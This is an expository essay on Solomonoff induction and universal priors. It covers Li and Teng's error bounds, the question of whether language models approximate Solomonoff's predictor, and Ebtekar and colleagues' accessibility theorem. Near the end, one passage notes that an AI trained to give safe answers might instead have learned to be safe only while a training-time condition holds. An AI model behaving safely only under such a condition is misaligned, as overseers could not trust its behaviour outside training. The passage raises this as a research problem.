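This bound can be close to tight. Suppose a pattern starts with an opening that the mixture produces once in a billion sequences, and a network predicts perfectly except that, after this opening, it treats the next 100,000 bits as coin flips. Its average training loss rises by at most 0.0001 bits per sequence, too little to notice, but it loses 100,000 bits on that pattern. Li and Teng prove that for a universal mixture, infinitely many computable sources allow losses of this order.

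The average case is much milder: if we pick sources at random with their training weights, the expected excess log loss is at most η. A network can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark but very badly on a rare but simple pattern, and you can't tell this from its training loss. One remedy is to train on more data from the rare sources. If a family of sources makes up a share λ of the training sequences, the guarantee for the family as a whole depends on η/λ, however rare its members would otherwise be.

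The same analysis weakens a familiar defence of the universal prior. For the exact predictor, changing to a machine with a 100-bit translator adds at most about 100 bits to the total penalty. For an imperfect copy, Li and Teng's bound on the average excess error is proportional to c + 4^c · η, where c is the largest difference in program length between the two machines. At c = 100, 4^c is about 10^60. This is only an upper bound, and a network could do much better. But the invariance theorem no longer assures us that a network trained on one machine's programs will do well on another's. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, and say that they checked and revised them all.)

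### Do language models already approximate M?

Some researchers think that ordinary language models are already approaching M, Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues write that one could read the models' in-context learning as a sign that they roughly approximate it. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wan and Mei that makes the claim in its title, *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*.

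One meaning of such a claim is that the universal predictor M predicts as well as any language model, up to a constant. This follows from the general bound on M's total penalty. For Chinchilla, the constant is at most about 1.1 trillion bits, the size of its weights. But the bound holds for any computable predictor, including a bad one.

The claim that a language model predicts nearly as well as any short program does not follow from minimising log loss alone. The training data would have to come from something like a universal mixture, and training would have to approximate that mixture well enough to satisfy the demanding condition in Li and Teng's theorem. Human text contains traces of many processes, but people did not sample it from random programs. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with number sequences fit the claim, though they used a language of familiar arithmetic expressions.

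For some sequences the claim is almost certainly false. A secure cryptographic generator turns a 128-bit key into an endless stream of bits that look random. If the generator's code takes 2,000 bits, M makes at most about 2,100 wrong guesses and then predicts every later bit correctly. But a generator counts as secure only if no practical method can predict its output noticeably better than chance, and a language model is a practical method. More or better pretraining would not help unless it broke the generator. If language models approximate any predictor in this family, it must be one with a strict limit on running time.

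Another approach is to change what training minimises. In 2026 Shaw and colleagues proposed description-length objectives for transformers. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* explains that they use the computational universality of transformers to construct a prior over weights that reflects the algorithmic complexity of the function the weights compute. They also propose a training objective to search for transformers with low complexity. Ordinary weight decay penalises the size of the weights, whereas this kind of objective penalises something closer to program length. It changes which network is best, but gradient descent still has to find that network, and it can fail to find even a function with a very short description, such as the parity of a hidden subset.

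### The information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues ask which predictors we could actually use, rather than which language is truly simple, because every bias counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They call these predictors accessible, following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz. "Always predict 1" is accessible because it is short, and a large software library is accessible because we can download it with a short command. A predictor that contains next year's sports results is not accessible, however well it would perform.

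They measure accessibility by the length of the shortest pointer. One can point to the text of *Hamlet* by writing out the whole play, by giving a compressed file, by giving a command that downloads it, or by writing "Text of Hamlet" to someone who knows where to find a copy. Each description is shorter than the one before, and each requires the reader to have more already. An information vantage point is a reference machine U together with all the background data q that its user can consult. The corresponding universal prior is

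M^q(x) is the probability that U produces output beginning with x when its program is a sequence of coin flips and it can look things up in q.

A program that fetches a long text from q needs only enough bits to find it. Otherwise M^q works exactly like M.

Their main theorem compares M^q with a rival predictor whose code is p. Write M^(p,q) for the universal prior of someone who has both p and q as background data. The amount of information that p contains about the data x, beyond what q already provides, is

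I(p : x) = log2 [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)].

If having p makes the data a thousand times as probable, then p contains about 10 bits of information about the data. The theorem says that

log loss of M^q − log loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + a constant,

where the constant depends only on U. In other words, a rival can beat M^q only by as much as its code already says about the data. The proof takes three steps.

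1. Anyone who has p as background data can run the rival with one short, fixed instruction. So M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives to x.
2. Extra background data can't do much harm, because a program can ignore them at a fixed cost. So M^(p,q)(x) is at least a fixed fraction of M^p(x).
3. The difference in log loss is log2 of the rival's probability divided by M^q(x). By the first two steps, this is at most log2 [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)] plus a constant.

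The usual bound includes the full length of the rival's code p, whereas this one includes only I(p : x), the information the code shares with the data x. Adding a billion random digits unrelated to the data makes the code much longer but keeps I(p : x) small, and the digits don't help the rival predict. If the code contains the first 300 bits of the test data, the rival may win by about 300 bits, but that lead shouldn't count in its favor.

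A further theorem limits an engineer's ability to write a better rival without seeing the data. If a program of r bits, with access to q and a supply of random bits, writes the rival's code, that code contains on average at most r bits of information about the data, plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by 30 bits is less than one in a billion. The same limit applies to the engineer if her thinking is a computation that starts from the same background data.

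The earlier problem with the numbers from 0 to 18 shows what accessibility adds. Modulo 19, both x and the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit the observations at 4, 8 and 11, but they differ at 0. Standard learning theory recommends choosing from a small class of functions to avoid overfitting, which favors the 361 straight lines over the 130,321 functions of the form ax³ + bx² + cx + d. But there are also exactly 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + cx + d, and one of them fits the data just as well, so we can't choose between these two classes by size. Preferring low degree doesn't work in general either, since no low-degree polynomial closely matches a simple step function that outputs 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for larger inputs.

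Ebtekar and colleagues answer that we could have picked out x after the first observation, but not the cubic, because selecting it in advance would have required information equivalent to the three observations. A rough calculation supports them. The cubic is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), one of 969 functions we get by choosing three different numbers for the brackets. Specifying the right one takes about 10 bits, which encode the inputs we are going to see. Suppose a learner gives probability 1/2 to x and divides the other half equally among the 969 cubics. After the three observations, only one cubic is left, and the odds are 969 to 1 in favour of x.

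### Does this settle the choice of machine?

The calculation assumes that "x" is at least as easy to write as the whole family of cubics. On a machine with x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 as a built-in instruction, x would need the longer description. Ebtekar and colleagues can reply that nobody has such a machine. Our computers and textbooks contain the function x, but nobody had a particular reason to include this cubic. We can check this without judging what is simple in itself.

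Formally, though, the choice of machine remains. In an appendix, they point out that any finite background data can be built into another universal machine. The prior M^q is then the ordinary universal prior of that machine, so choosing q is one way to choose a reference machine. Müller's argument against natural machines does not rule this out, because it covers only attempts to pick a machine using only the relations between machines.

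The proposal greatly weakens the objection that U is a bad machine and V would be better. If we have access to V, we can put an interpreter for it into q. M^q then predicts nearly as well as V's universal prior, with an extra loss of at most the length of a pointer to the interpreter, plus a constant. Including an unwelcome machine in q as well, such as Neth's "gruesome" one, adds little to the total loss.

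But pointers have different lengths, which depend on how someone arranges the data. In a collection of a trillion documents, an item near the start needs only a few bits, while a typical item needs at least 40. Two users with the same documents in a different order could therefore disagree about the relative probability of two hypotheses by a factor of a trillion or more before they see any evidence. Ebtekar and colleagues make a related point about Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. The library is useless as background data because directions to a particular book would be as long as the book itself, unless the librarian has put some books in special places. They propose that people agree on a minimal U, perhaps guided by physics, and choose it so that the constants in the theorems are small. This choice is a convention, and it can still determine the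 prediction when the data is short.

The prediction also depends on whether we treat earlier observations as background or as data. Suppose we have seen a million zeros. If they are part of the sequence we are predicting, M gives a tiny probability to a 1 coming next, and this probability goes to zero as the run gets longer. If we put the same zeros into q and start a new sequence, the probability of a 1 stays above some fixed positive number, however many zeros q contains. This is because M^q has to predict nearly as well as "always 1" on the new sequence alone, however badly that predictor would have done on the zeros in q.

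A pretrained language model resembles the case with a new sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that q could include the training data or the weights, and each new text is then a fresh start. The guarantee then holds separately for every text, but the bits needed for learning add up across texts. If learning some general fact takes 100 bits, a predictor that starts afresh on each of 1,000 texts may need up to 100,000 bits in total, while one that treats all the texts as one long sequence needs about 100.

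"Accessible" also has an unusual meaning here, because the theory ignores running time. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. A secure cryptographic generator's 128-bit key also counts as accessible because it is short, although no one could find it by searching. They mention time-limited versions of accessibility for future work. Running all programs side by side would compete with short, fast predictors, but the slowdown is exponential in the length of the predictor's program, about a factor of 10^30 for 100 bits.

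The theorem is also limited to log loss. A predictor that has to choose 0 or 1 can't hedge, and Putnam's construction then gives a sequence on which M^q guesses wrong every time. On the same sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, though neither contains any information about the sequence. Such a sequence is not computable, so this doesn't contradict the limit on wrong guesses for computable sequences, but it shows that the theorem doesn't carry over directly to decisions. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which stops an agent from ever testing its false belief, is therefore still a problem.

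The theorem also doesn't guarantee that M^q will predict well, since the world may follow rules that take a very long program to describe, even with all our background data. It only rules out a much better predictor that we could have built instead. Ebtekar and colleagues think this is useful when a learner makes a mistake. If an image classifier recognises water birds by the water behind them, and M^q would do the same with the same data, then a better algorithm won't help, and the engineers have to supply the information that makes people guess differently. They describe a similar problem in AI safety, where an AI trained to give safe answers could equally well have learned to be safe only while some condition holds, if that condition happened to hold throughout training. Nobody can calculate M^q, so for now we can only reason about what it would do in such cases.

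### What the theorem leaves open about networks

These theorems all concern an ideal predictor and do not involve gradient descent or layers. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the evidence for neural networks as preliminary, and most of it concerns other quantities: the volume of weight space that narrow networks fill, the weight norm that tracks circuit size, and the success of random search on small problems. They acknowledge that narrow networks are not quite the same as short programs, and that it is unclear whether practical training methods minimise the weight norm.

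Ebtekar and colleagues' most important caveat concerns Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments with universal data. The networks were trained on 64 million sequences, but with 17 symbols there are about 10^315 possible sequences of length 256. A network could fit all its training data and still behave in any way at all on the rest, so the training data can't fully explain why such a network predicts well on new sequences. Its architecture and training method must already have favoured suitable continuations. Ebtekar and colleagues call for research into how far successful architectures have such a bias before training.
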